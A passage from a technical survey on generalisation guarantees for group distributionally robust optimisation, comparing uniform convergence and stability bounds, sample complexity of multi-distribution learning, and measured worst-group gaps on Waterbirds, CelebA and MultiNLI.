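Regularised training avoids this by fitting the data less closely. With 10,000 examples and constants set to one, the models that must fail have training risks within about 0.000001 of the minimum. Training with a penalty of order $1/\sqrt n$ allows a training risk about 0.01 above the minimum and achieves an excess risk of the same order. An accurate solver for unpenalised group DRO can therefore return a worse model than a solver for the penalised objective, even though the unpenalised model has a lower training risk.

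A bad minimiser matters in practice only if an algorithm finds it. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024) builds on Feldman's construction to study gradient methods, and Burla and Livni apply their own to gradient descent on the whole training set. For $T$ steps of size $\eta$, they prove that the generalisation error can reach order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{n^{3/2}}},$$

while the best upper bound is of order $\eta\sqrt T+\eta T/n$. With 10,000 examples, $10^8$ steps of size $10^{-6}$ make $\eta T=100$, and gradient descent then learns at the rate $1/\sqrt n$. If training goes on a hundred times as long, the lower bound is 0.1 with constants set to one, and the upper bound is about 1. After ten thousand times as long, the lower bound guarantees an error that does not shrink as $n$ grows. The gap between the two bounds leaves open how soon overfitting begins.

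### Ten groups with 10,000 parameters

For ten groups of 10,000 examples each, a model with $d=10{,}000$ parameters in the unit ball, and a convex loss with $B=L=1$, the covering bound on the gap is 1.65 at $\delta=0.05$, more than the largest possible loss.

Feldman's construction shows how much a better proof could improve a uniform convergence bound. In 10,000 dimensions, the set $W$ contains at least $e^{1250}$ vectors. A typical vector appears in about half of the 10,000 training subsets, but with so many vectors, the least frequent one appears in only about 25.5 per cent. Its training risk is 0.628 and its population risk is 0.75, so any valid uniform convergence bound must allow a gap of at least 0.12.

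Minimising the training risk is safer here, because the vector with the gap of 0.12 is not a minimiser. But if each subset instead includes a vector with probability 0.1175, some vector is likely to be missing from all 10,000 subsets, and a learner that returns that vector has an excess risk of 0.059.

For regularised group DRO, the bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen gives no information at this sample size, because its proved constants are too large. The mean-square bound from 2018 does better for ten groups. With a model penalty of $\mu=0.11$ and an entropy term of $\nu=0.014$, the expected excess worst-group risk is at most the sum of three parts:

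- The two penalties cause a bias of at most 0.087.
- The expected largest per-group gap of the trained model is at most 0.098.
- The training risk of the best model exceeds its population risk by at most 0.011 on average.

The stability bound totals 0.20 in any number of dimensions, which is still above 0.12, the best conceivable uniform convergence bound. For larger problems, stability gives the smaller bound. If $d$ and $n$ both rise to 40,000, the stability bound falls to 0.10, while the necessary gap stays at 0.12 because it depends only on the ratio $d/n$.

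### The same sizes with linear predictors

Suppose instead that the model is a linear predictor with logistic loss, and that the weights and inputs both have length at most 1. There are still ten groups of 10,000 examples and 10,000 parameters, and $B=L=1$ as before. The Rademacher complexity is at most $1/\sqrt n=0.01$ in any dimension. With the deviations over the ten groups added, uniform convergence bounds the expected excess worst-group risk of plain group DRO by 0.041. The stability bound for the regularised version is still 0.20, because the stability argument does not use the linear structure.

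Both bounds are of order $1/\sqrt n$, so stability no longer has an advantage. A linear predictor's loss depends on each example only through one inner product. In Feldman's problem, each example contains about half of the $e^{1250}$ vectors and the loss takes the maximum over all of them, so the learner has far more ways to fit the sample by chance.

Which argument is better therefore depends on whether some measure of the class, such as a norm, keeps its complexity small, not just on the number of parameters. When no such measure is available and the loss is convex, stability is the safer basis for a guarantee.

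### VC classes under the zero–one loss

The comparison reverses for classifiers under the zero–one loss. For example, the class of classifiers on the real line that label every input at or above some threshold as positive has VC dimension 1. For ten groups of 10,000 examples, the uniform convergence bound on the gap is then 0.061 at $\delta=0.05$.

A learner that minimises training error over this class has $\gamma=1$, the worst possible value. Suppose the largest input labelled "no" is 0.2, the smallest labelled "yes" is 0.8, and the learner puts the threshold halfway between them, at 0.5. Replacing one of the other examples with an input of 0.6 labelled "no" moves the threshold to 0.7. The answer at 0.65 then changes from "yes" to "no", so the loss there changes by 1. By Kutin and Niyogi's argument, every deterministic learner with yes-or-no answers has $\gamma=1$ unless it ignores the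 data.

This worst case is far from typical. If 10,000 inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbouring inputs are about 0.0001 apart, and replacing one usually changes the answer on only a tiny fraction of new inputs.

Feldman notes that in binary classification uniform convergence is also necessary for learning, so any method needs nearly as many examples as uniform convergence does. This holds for a single distribution, but with several groups, a learner that can choose which group to sample from needs far fewer examples than uniform convergence within every group requires.

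### Stability of a set of models

Some bounds combine uniform convergence with stability. Foster and others (2019) consider an algorithm that uses the sample $S$ to narrow the class to a set $\Theta_S$ of candidates. The family of these sets is $\beta$-stable if, for any $S'$ that differs from $S$ in one example, every model in $\Theta_S$ has a counterpart in $\Theta_{S'}$ whose loss differs by at most $\beta$ at every test point. This definition reduces to uniform stability when each set contains one model. If the set is the same for every sample, $\beta=0$ and the usual Rademacher bound applies.

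Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, find two practical problems with this approach. The definition does not account for the algorithm's random numbers. It also comes with a modified Rademacher complexity that one could compute only by training on every mixture of two samples, and the number of these mixtures is exponential in $n$. Their own definition averages over the random numbers, and for any $J$ that divides $n$ it gives

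$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{\theta\in\Theta_S}\bigl(R(\theta)-\hat R(\theta)\bigr)\le2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Rad}_J(\Theta_S)+2J\beta.$$

Here $\mathrm{Rad}_J$ is the ordinary Rademacher complexity on $J$ fresh examples. For a single model, setting $J=1$ makes the complexity zero and leaves $2\beta$, which is twice the bound from the exchange argument. For a fixed class, setting $J=n$ recovers uniform convergence.

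Between these extremes the bound is weaker. If the complexity is $1/\sqrt J$ and $\beta=1/n$, the bound for 10,000 examples is smallest when $J$ is near 292, where it is about 0.18. A fixed class of the same complexity has a bound of 0.02. In general the rate is $\beta^{1/3}$.

The main application is to the sequence of models produced during training. If each model is stable, the stability parameter of the whole sequence is at most $L$ times the sum of the models' stability parameters. For stochastic gradient descent on a smooth convex loss, this sum is of order $T^2/n$ after $T$ steps in the worst case. With 10,000 examples, the sum is about 1 after 100 steps, so the bound as it stands is useful only for short stretches of training or step sizes that shrink quickly.

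"Worst-case" in the title refers to the worst model in the set on one distribution, not the worst group. A union bound cannot extend the result to several groups because the result bounds only an expectation. The earlier argument for group DRO without an entropy term combines the two ideas in a way that works for groups, using a covering argument for the group weights and stability for the model.

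### Learning as a game

Suppose the learner can draw a fresh example from any group at any time. In round $t$ it holds a model $\theta_t$ and group weights $q_t$, and updates both. Let $\mathrm{Reg}_\theta$ be the amount by which the average weighted risk over $T$ rounds exceeds that of the best fixed model, and $\mathrm{Reg}_q$ the amount by which it falls short of the value for the best fixed weights. If the loss is convex, the average model $\bar\theta$ satisfies

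$$R(\bar\theta)\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_gq_{t,g}R_g(\theta_t)+\mathrm{Reg}_q\le\min_\theta\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_gq_{t,g}R_g(\theta)+\mathrm{Reg}_\theta+\mathrm{Reg}_q.$$

A weighted average of group risks cannot exceed the largest of them, so the minimum on the right is at most the smallest worst-group risk. The excess risk is therefore at most $\mathrm{Reg}_\theta+\mathrm{Reg}_q$. The proof involves no training risk or generalisation gap, because each example is used only once and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient.

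With one example per round, a gradient method for the model has $\mathrm{Reg}_\theta$ of order $Lr/\sqrt T$. The weights are harder to update because the learner observes the loss only in the group it just sampled. Bandit algorithms, which are designed for this setting, reach $\mathrm{Reg}_q$ of order $B\sqrt{G\log G/T}$. Since $N=T$, the excess risk falls below $\varepsilon$ after about $G\log G/\varepsilon^2$ examples, with the other quantities fixed.

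No method can do much better. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka prove in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) that some problems require order $G/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which corresponds to an excess risk of order $\sqrt{G/N}$. A choice between two models illustrates why. Model A has an error rate of 0.5 in every group, except that in one unknown group it may be $0.5+4\varepsilon$. Model B has an error rate of $0.5+2\varepsilon$ in every group. To keep its excess risk below $2\varepsilon$, a learner must choose B exactly when the exceptional group exists. Detecting a difference of $4\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples from that group, and the learner has to check all $G$ groups to find it.

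Soma and co-workers also ran their algorithms on the Adult census data. The error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, as the theory predicts, although one variant converged faster than its guarantee, reaching an error of 0.0001 after a million steps.

Their upper bound is one of two analyses in which Zhang and colleagues found dependency problems. The objection does not concern the lower bound. The other analysis, by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), reuses examples. In a bandit method, the current model depends on which groups the learner happened to sample earlier, so the losses used to update the weights are not fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues use a bandit algorithm that allows for this dependence and obtain order $G\log G/\varepsilon^2$ with high probability.

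Fixed budgets also allow some adaptation. If group $g$ can supply only $n_g$ examples, Zhang and colleagues weight the groups' risks differently and use larger batches from larger groups. The error in group $g$, measured against the optimum of the weighted problem, is then of order

$$\left(\frac1{\min_kn_k}+\frac1{\sqrt{n_g}}\right)\log G.$$

Ignoring the logarithm, this is 0.015 for a group of 10,000 examples and 0.076 for a group of 200, so the large group keeps most of the benefit of its size.

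### Why adaptive sampling helps with VC classes

For convex, Lipschitz losses, choosing adaptively which groups to sample does not improve the order of the rate, because regularised group DRO with a fixed, equal number of samples per group already reaches $\sqrt{G/N}$ up to logarithms. For VC classes, the difference between adaptive and fixed sampling is large, and researchers study it as multi-distribution learning.

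When the sample size is fixed and equal across groups, uniform convergence requires about $v/\varepsilon^2$ examples per group, or $vG/\varepsilon^2$ in total. An adaptive learner needs about $(v+G)/\varepsilon^2$ in total. With $v=100$, $G=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the totals are 2,000,000 examples for fixed sampling and 60,000 for adaptive sampling.

A VC class of dimension 100 can be hard to learn in one group or slightly hard in many, but it cannot be as hard as possible in fifty unrelated groups at once. If a learner's sample sizes are fixed in advance, it needs enough examples from every group to cover the possibility that the group is hard. An adaptive learner finds the hard groups as it samples and draws most of its examples from them.

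The rate took several steps to establish. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao formulated the problem as a game and proved a bound of order $(\log M+G)/\varepsilon^2$ for a finite class of $M$ classifiers. For infinite classes they proved a lower bound of order $(v+G)/\varepsilon^2$, but their upper bound contained an extra $vG/\varepsilon$ term. The direct approach for infinite classes is to learn a new classifier from about $v/\varepsilon^2$ fresh examples in each of about $\log G/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. This requires order $v/\varepsilon^4$ examples, which is 16 million in the numerical case even without the logarithm.

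In 2024, Zihan Zhang et al. and Peng independently removed the need for the extra examples. Zihan Zhang et al.'s algorithm keeps old examples and draws more from a group only when that group's weight exceeds its previous maximum. They prove that the sum of the groups' maximum weights is small, so the algorithm seldom needs many new examples.

A low error makes the task easier for both kinds of learner. If the smallest attainable worst-group error is $\nu^*$, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, give upper bounds of

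$$\frac{vG(\nu^*+\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{(v+G)(\nu^*+\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for fixed equal samples and adaptive sampling. At $\nu^*=0.05$ the two totals in the example fall to 200,000 and 6,000, and their ratio stays the same.

The same work also studies learners that have unlimited access to unlabelled examples, so that only the labels they request are counted. Such a learner can skip any input on which all remaining candidate classifiers agree. However, the number of labels needed still grows with the number of groups $G$. A learner that must return a single classifier from the class needs at least order $G\nu^*/\varepsilon^2$ labels when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\nu^*$. In the example, $G\nu^*/\varepsilon^2$ is 1,000.

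In the convex game, the classifiers from different rounds can be averaged. The zero–one loss is not convex, so the optimal adaptive methods return a random mixture of classifiers instead. As with bounds averaged over seeds, a single classifier drawn from the mixture may have a much higher worst-group error. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) reports that earlier work shows it is computationally hard to make these methods deterministic.

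### How many rounds of sampling are necessary

Adaptive sampling takes time because each request depends on earlier results. A hospital network that can collect data only once a year would need a method with few rounds. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) determines how the number of examples needed grows when the number of rounds is limited.

They first suppose that some classifier in the class makes no mistakes in any group. With $k$ rounds, their algorithm needs about

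$$\frac{v\,G^{2/k}+G}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. In each round it learns a classifier on a weighted mixture of the groups, tests it on every group, and raises the weights of the groups where its error is too high. At the end, the classifiers vote. For $v=100$, $G=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, one round of equal samples costs 100,000 examples, four rounds cost about 15,000, and about $\log G$ rounds bring the number down to 3,000.

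Part of this sample requirement is unavoidable, because every method with $k$ rounds needs at least order $vG^{1/k}$ examples, up to logarithms. The proof uses groups whose difficulties differ and are unknown to the learner. With 100 groups, for instance, one might need $v$ examples, ten might need $v/10$ each, and the other 89 only $v/100$ each. A small sample from a difficult group gives the learner no information about its difficulty.

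A learner with three rounds takes $v/100$ examples from each of the 100 groups, then $v/10$ from each of the eleven groups it has not yet learned, and finally $v$ from the last one, for a total of about $3.1v$. With two rounds, it must skip a step, either by taking $v/10$ from each of the 100 groups at the start or by taking $v$ from each of the eleven groups at the end. Either choice requires more than $10v$ examples.

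When no perfect classifier exists, Haghtalab and colleagues' method uses the optimal $(v+G)/\varepsilon^2$ examples and about $\sqrt G$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier methods with the same number of examples took about $\log G/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For 50 groups and $\varepsilon=0.05$, these formulas give about 7 and 1,600 rounds. It is still unknown whether the number of rounds could grow only logarithmically with $G$. Haghtalab and colleagues rule this out for an abstract optimisation problem that captures most existing methods, but a different kind of method might avoid that limit.

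### Label noise and fast rates

On one distribution, the number of examples needed grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$ when a perfect classifier exists or when the labels have bounded noise. Bounded noise means that the best classifier is in the class and errs with probability at most $\eta<1/2$ at every input. In that case, about $v/(\varepsilon(1-2\eta))$ examples are enough. With several groups, one might hope for $(v+G)/\varepsilon$.

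Hanashiro and colleagues prove that this hope fails, even if the same classifier is best in every group and the learner may return a separate classifier for each. With a noise rate of 1/4, every method needs at least order

$$\frac v\varepsilon+G\min\left\{\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\frac v\varepsilon\right\}$$

examples. In the case with $v=100$, $G=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is 22,000, compared with the hoped-for 3,000. It is still below the 60,000 for arbitrary labels.

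The extra examples are needed to check the classifier in each group. A classifier trained on a mixture of groups may be nearly optimal in most of them and poor in a few. To check a group, the learner can either distinguish an error rate of 0.25 from one of $0.25+\varepsilon$, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, or learn the best classifier for that group from scratch with about $v/\varepsilon$ examples and compare the two classifiers. The lower bound shows that no method improves on the smaller of these two sample sizes in every group. If the noise rate is no larger than about $\varepsilon$, checking takes few enough examples that the fast rate returns.

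The learner can need still more examples if it must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible error in each group without knowing that error. In this setting, if the noise rate can vary between inputs, the lower bound gains a term of order $G\sqrt v/\varepsilon$, which is another 10,000 examples in the same case. On a single distribution, constant and varying noise of this kind require about the same number of examples.

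## Worst-group gaps measured in trained neural networks

Measuring a worst-group gap requires the worst-group figure on both the training and test data. Test accuracy alone does not show whether a network failed to fit a group or fitted it and then failed on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues reported both figures in 2019, and later work starts from their experiments.

The networks were pretrained, then fine-tuned (trained further) on each task. Waterbirds and CelebA used ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, and MultiNLI used BERT, a language model. The groups combine the label with an attribute that usually accompanies it in the training data, such as the background or the person's gender. Accuracy is one minus the zero–one risk, so the worst-group gap equals the worst-group training accuracy minus the worst-group test accuracy. The table gives accuracies in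 per cent and the gaps computed from them in percentage points.

| Dataset and setting | Ordinary training: train / test | Gap | Group DRO: train / test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0 / 60.0 | 40.0 | 100.0 / 76.9 | 23.1 |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9 / 41.1 | 58.8 | 100.0 / 41.1 | 58.9 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9 / 65.7 | 34.2 | 99.0 / 66.4 | 32.6 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7 / 21.3 | 14.4 | 97.5 / 84.6 | 12.9 |
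| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4 / 37.8 | 2.6 | 93.4 / 86.7 | 6.7 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 / 6.7 | 0.4 | 74.2 / 86.0 | −11.8 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 / 25.0 | −10.8 | 85.1 / 88.3 | −3.2 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 / 66.0 | 12.6 | 83.3 / 77.7 | 5.6 |

With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both fit nearly every training example. The worst-group training loss is then close to zero with either method, so group DRO has almost nothing left to minimise. On CelebA, its worst-group test accuracy is no better than that of ordinary training. Average accuracy hides the problem, since the gap between training and test on CelebA is only about 5 points by that measure.

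The strong penalty is a quadratic penalty on the parameters, with its coefficient raised from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The network can then no longer fit every training example, and the two methods fail to fit different ones, which for ordinary training are those in the rare group. On CelebA, ordinary training has a smaller gap than group DRO (2.6 points against 6.7), but its worst-group test accuracy is 37.8 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for group DRO.

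With early stopping, ResNet-50 trains for one pass through the data and BERT for three, instead of between 20 and 300 passes. Some of the resulting gaps are negative. Chance does not explain this on Waterbirds, where ordinary training also has an average accuracy 7.6 points higher on the test data than on the 4,795 training examples. This is probably because the training accuracies were measured during the single pass, while the network was still improving. If so, these rows do not measure the final network's gap.

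### The sampling term for CelebA

The smallest group in CelebA, blond-haired men, has 1,387 training examples. With four groups, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the sampling term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2\cdot4/0.05)}{2\cdot1387}}\approx0.043.$$

For a classifier chosen without the data, the gap would therefore exceed 4.3 points with probability at most 5 per cent. The measured gap under standard settings is nearly fourteen times as large. Error in the test accuracy cannot explain this, because with 180 blond men in the test set, the accuracy of 41.1 per cent has a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Most of the gap must come from the network's dependence on its training examples.

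With the strong penalty, group DRO's gap is 6.7 points. This is above the fixed model's limit of 4.3 points, but the test accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the measured gap is compatible with that limit.

Hoeffding's inequality can also be too loose to detect overfitting. For the smallest group in Waterbirds, which has 56 training examples, the limit is 21 points. Sagawa and colleagues report that, under the strong penalty, group DRO has a gap of 15.4 points in this group, compared with 1.0 in the largest. The network classifies all 56 training examples correctly, but only 84.6 per cent of the test examples. A fixed classifier with that test accuracy would get all 56 right in fewer than one in 10,000 samples, so the network has overfitted this group even though its gap is below the limit.

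The same figures illustrate the inequality for maxima. The worst-group gap is 12.9 points, smaller than the smallest group's gap of 15.4 points, because another group has the lowest training accuracy.

### What a complexity or stability term would add

The covering bound adds a term of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d$ = 25 million parameters and $n$ = 1,387 examples, $\sqrt{d/(2n)}$ is about 95, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1. The Rademacher bound is just as uninformative if the network class can fit any labelling of the sample. An informative bound would need a complexity measure that accounts for the penalty or the training method. The guarantee of Sohoni and colleagues gives only the order of the excess risk, without specifying the constants, so we cannot calculate a numerical bound for these networks from it.

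PAC-Bayes bounds are one possible approach, because one can compute their complexity term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, for a trained network with randomised weights. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2025) proves such bounds for a family of risks that capture imbalances between subgroups. Some of these bounds are "disintegrated", meaning they hold for a single randomly drawn model and not just on average over models.

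The measured gap limits how small a stability bound can be, because $\gamma_g$ is at least the expected gap in the group, by the exchange argument. The zero–one loss of a deterministic classifier has $\gamma=1$, so we use the error rate averaged over random seeds, which can have a smaller $\gamma$. If the CelebA runs are typical, $\gamma_g$ for blond men is at least about 0.59 under standard settings and at least about 0.07 with the strong penalty.

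Even 0.07 is far too large for the tail bounds. At this sample size, the 2002 bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff, applied to one group at a time, is

$$111\,\gamma_g+0.040.$$

It exceeds 7 for the strongly regularised network. The whole bound would be below 0.1 only if $\gamma_g$ were below 0.00054. The bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen multiplies $\gamma_g$ by 393 and is even looser. It would be about 0.35 with all its constants set to one, which is five times the measured gap.

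The known uniform stability theorems, with their proved constants, therefore cannot give an informative guarantee on this network's error rate. A continuous loss such as clipped cross-entropy might give a better guarantee, but checking this would require training and test losses for each group, and Sagawa and colleagues' table lists accuracies instead. They compute neither a stability constant nor a complexity term, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so for a network trained with group DRO on these data.

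### The group adjustment

Because small groups tend to have larger gaps, Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss. The learner minimises

$$\max_g\left[\hat R_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right],$$

where one chooses the constant $C$ by its results on validation data. The added term makes a small group look worse than its training loss suggests, so training fits that group more closely.

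This has the same form as the uniform convergence bound with a separate margin for each group. The sampling part of that margin is

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log(G/\delta)}2}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

which corresponds to $C=1.48$ for $B=1$, four groups and $\delta=0.05$. A complexity term that falls like $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ would increase $C$ further. On Waterbirds, the best of the values from 0 to 5 was $C=2$, which is close to the sampling part alone. The agreement means little, however. The adjustment applies to cross-entropy, which has no natural limit $B$, and $C$ comes from tuning instead of from a failure probability.

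Only the differences between the groups' adjustments affect training, because adding the same amount to every group leaves the minimiser unchanged. The tuned $C$ therefore does not measure the part of the gap that all groups share. With $C=2$, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Where these two groups determine the maximum, training favours the smaller group until its loss is 0.23 lower than the larger group's.

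With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7. At $C=4$, accuracy rose on the small groups but fell on the large ones. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, or two of that group's 180 test images. The adjustment has less effect on CelebA because the groups are larger, and at $C=2$ it differs by less than 0.05 between the smallest and the largest group.

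### Gaps in each group

Later measurements show that group size only partly explains the gaps. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports training and test accuracy in all four Waterbirds groups for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. The last column gives the gap predicted by a rule of the form $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, with $C$ set to match the smallest group.

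| Group | Training examples | Train | Test | Gap | $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 97.6 | 96.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 47.8 | 35.7 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6 | 57.0 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

Landbirds on water have more than three times as many examples as waterbirds on land, but about the same gap. Both groups pair a bird with the less usual background, while the two groups with small gaps have the usual pairing. A network that relies on the background also classifies birds with the usual background correctly on new data, but it has to learn the rest from other features or memorise them. The comparison is rough, because for a fixed classifier chance alone would give the figure for 56 examples a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

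This network fits fewer than half of the landbirds on water, while the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained for 300 passes fits all of them. The worst-group gap is 12.2 points for this network and 40 for theirs. The gap therefore depends on the training run as well as the dataset and architecture.

You et al. then looked for parts of the network that store individual examples. They set one to three of its channels to zero, choosing those with the largest gradients or weights. Training accuracy changed by as much as 12 points in the two small groups and by at most about 2 points in the large ones. Test accuracy in the small groups stayed relatively stable, so the intervention narrows the gap mainly by lowering training accuracy.

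Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, used a similar idea to improve performance on new data. They also found a large gap for blond men in CelebA in an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. For each of 100 examples from this group, they identified the few neurons whose removal flips the model's prediction. Removing these neurons improved worst-group test accuracy in about 75 per cent of cases.

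Their method reserves some neurons in one layer for memorisation. All examples share a fifth of the layer's neurons, and each training example also uses its own random selection of the rest. At test time the network uses only the shared fifth. Worst-group test accuracy then settles at around 80 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent when the other neurons stay on. Since training accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, the remaining gap between worst-group training and test accuracy is at most about 20 points. Training does not use group labels.

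Very small datasets limit what any of these methods can do. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested group DRO on training sets of 800 examples, or 1,205 in one case. Group DRO increased accuracy in the minority groups but sometimes reduced it in the majority groups. The study suggests that the few minority examples may not represent their group well enough for the model to generalise better, which is the problem the sampling term describes.

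### Regularisation without proof of stability

The 2019 experiments show that regularisation can greatly shrink the worst-group gap. On CelebA, it reduced group DRO's gap from 58.9 to 6.7 points. The experiments do not show that uniform stability explains the reduction.

First, Sagawa and colleagues had to change the learning rate as well as the penalty, because strong penalties interact with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network. They lowered the rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 for Waterbirds and from 0.0001 to 0.00001 for CelebA. The lower rate may itself reduce overfitting.

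A penalty on the parameters also keeps them small, which reduces the complexity of the class, so the smaller gap is as consistent with uniform convergence over a smaller class as with stability. The proof that a quadratic penalty makes training stable requires a convex loss, which these networks do not have. With BERT on MultiNLI, penalties between 0.01 and 10 left worst-group accuracy the same or made it worse, although early stopping helped.

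A direct test of stability would replace one training example, retrain with the same seed and measure how much the loss changes on test examples. Repeating this for many examples would show whether regularisation reduces the changes. The test could refute a claimed value of $\gamma$ but not establish one, because uniform stability must hold for every possible training set and test point.

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) contains a lemma that could make such measurements more informative. The lemma bounds how much a test prediction changes when one training example is replaced. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first is the effect of the replaced example's gradient at the start of training. The second is the change between the two datasets in the transfer operator, which links the training data to the test predictions. Multiplying the sum by the Lipschitz constant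 of the loss gives a stability bound for that training run. A high-probability bound on the worst group would still require controlling these terms across the other samples that could have been drawn.

### Changes within a group

The bounds allow for changes in the groups' shares but not for changes within a group. Sagawa and colleagues changed only the shares when they put equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and water in the Waterbirds test set, so that they could measure accuracy in the rare groups more precisely. If the distribution within group $g$ changes and $R'_g$ is the risk on the new distribution, the difference between test and training figures splits into two parts:

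$$R'_g(\theta)-\hat R_g(\theta)=\bigl[R'_g(\theta)-R_g(\theta)\bigr]+\bigl[R_g(\theta)-\hat R_g(\theta)\bigr].$$

The bounds cover the second bracket, the generalisation gap. The first bracket does not shrink as the training sample grows. For a loss in $[0,B]$, it is at most $B$ times the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

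In 2026, Shen and colleagues built test sets with such changes. In their version of CelebA, all the blond men in the test data wear glasses and none in the training data do. The two distributions do not overlap, so their total variation distance is 1 and the general inequality gives no information. In CMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, they rotated the images of one group by 90 degrees. In CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the toxic comments that mention Black people also mention white people in the test data but not in the training data.

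The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. Hierarchical DRO, an earlier method by Jo and colleagues, also guards against changes within a group by moving each example's internal representation a limited distance in the most harmful direction. The last two methods are from Shen and colleagues.

| Method | CMNIST | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 59.2 | 34.8 |
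| Hierarchical DRO | 72.7 | 72.4 | 40.8 |
| Group DRO tuned during training | 73.9 | 77.0 | 57.9 |
| Hierarchical DRO tuned during training, one distance per group | 74.2 | 82.8 | 57.4 |

On the original CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.9 per cent with group DRO after tuning, about 30 points more than the 59.2 here. Much of this difference probably comes from the glasses, but the two teams trained their networks differently, and the changed test set contains only 116 blond men. Shen and colleagues do not report their networks' training accuracy, so their results do not separate the effect of the change from the generalisation gap.

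The improvements are also hard to attribute to protection within groups. On CivilComments, tuned group DRO moves no examples, yet it does slightly better than the hierarchical version with a separate distance for each group. Both tuned methods also train the network's internal representation on the validation data, so they learn from more data than plain group DRO. On CMNIST, the validation data include the rotated digits.

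Shen and colleagues left out Waterbirds, partly because some of its attribute labels are wrong and existing methods now perform similarly on it, with or without changes within groups. Their CelebA validation set contains no blond men with glasses, so they cannot use validation loss to choose how far the method should let examples move to prepare for such images.
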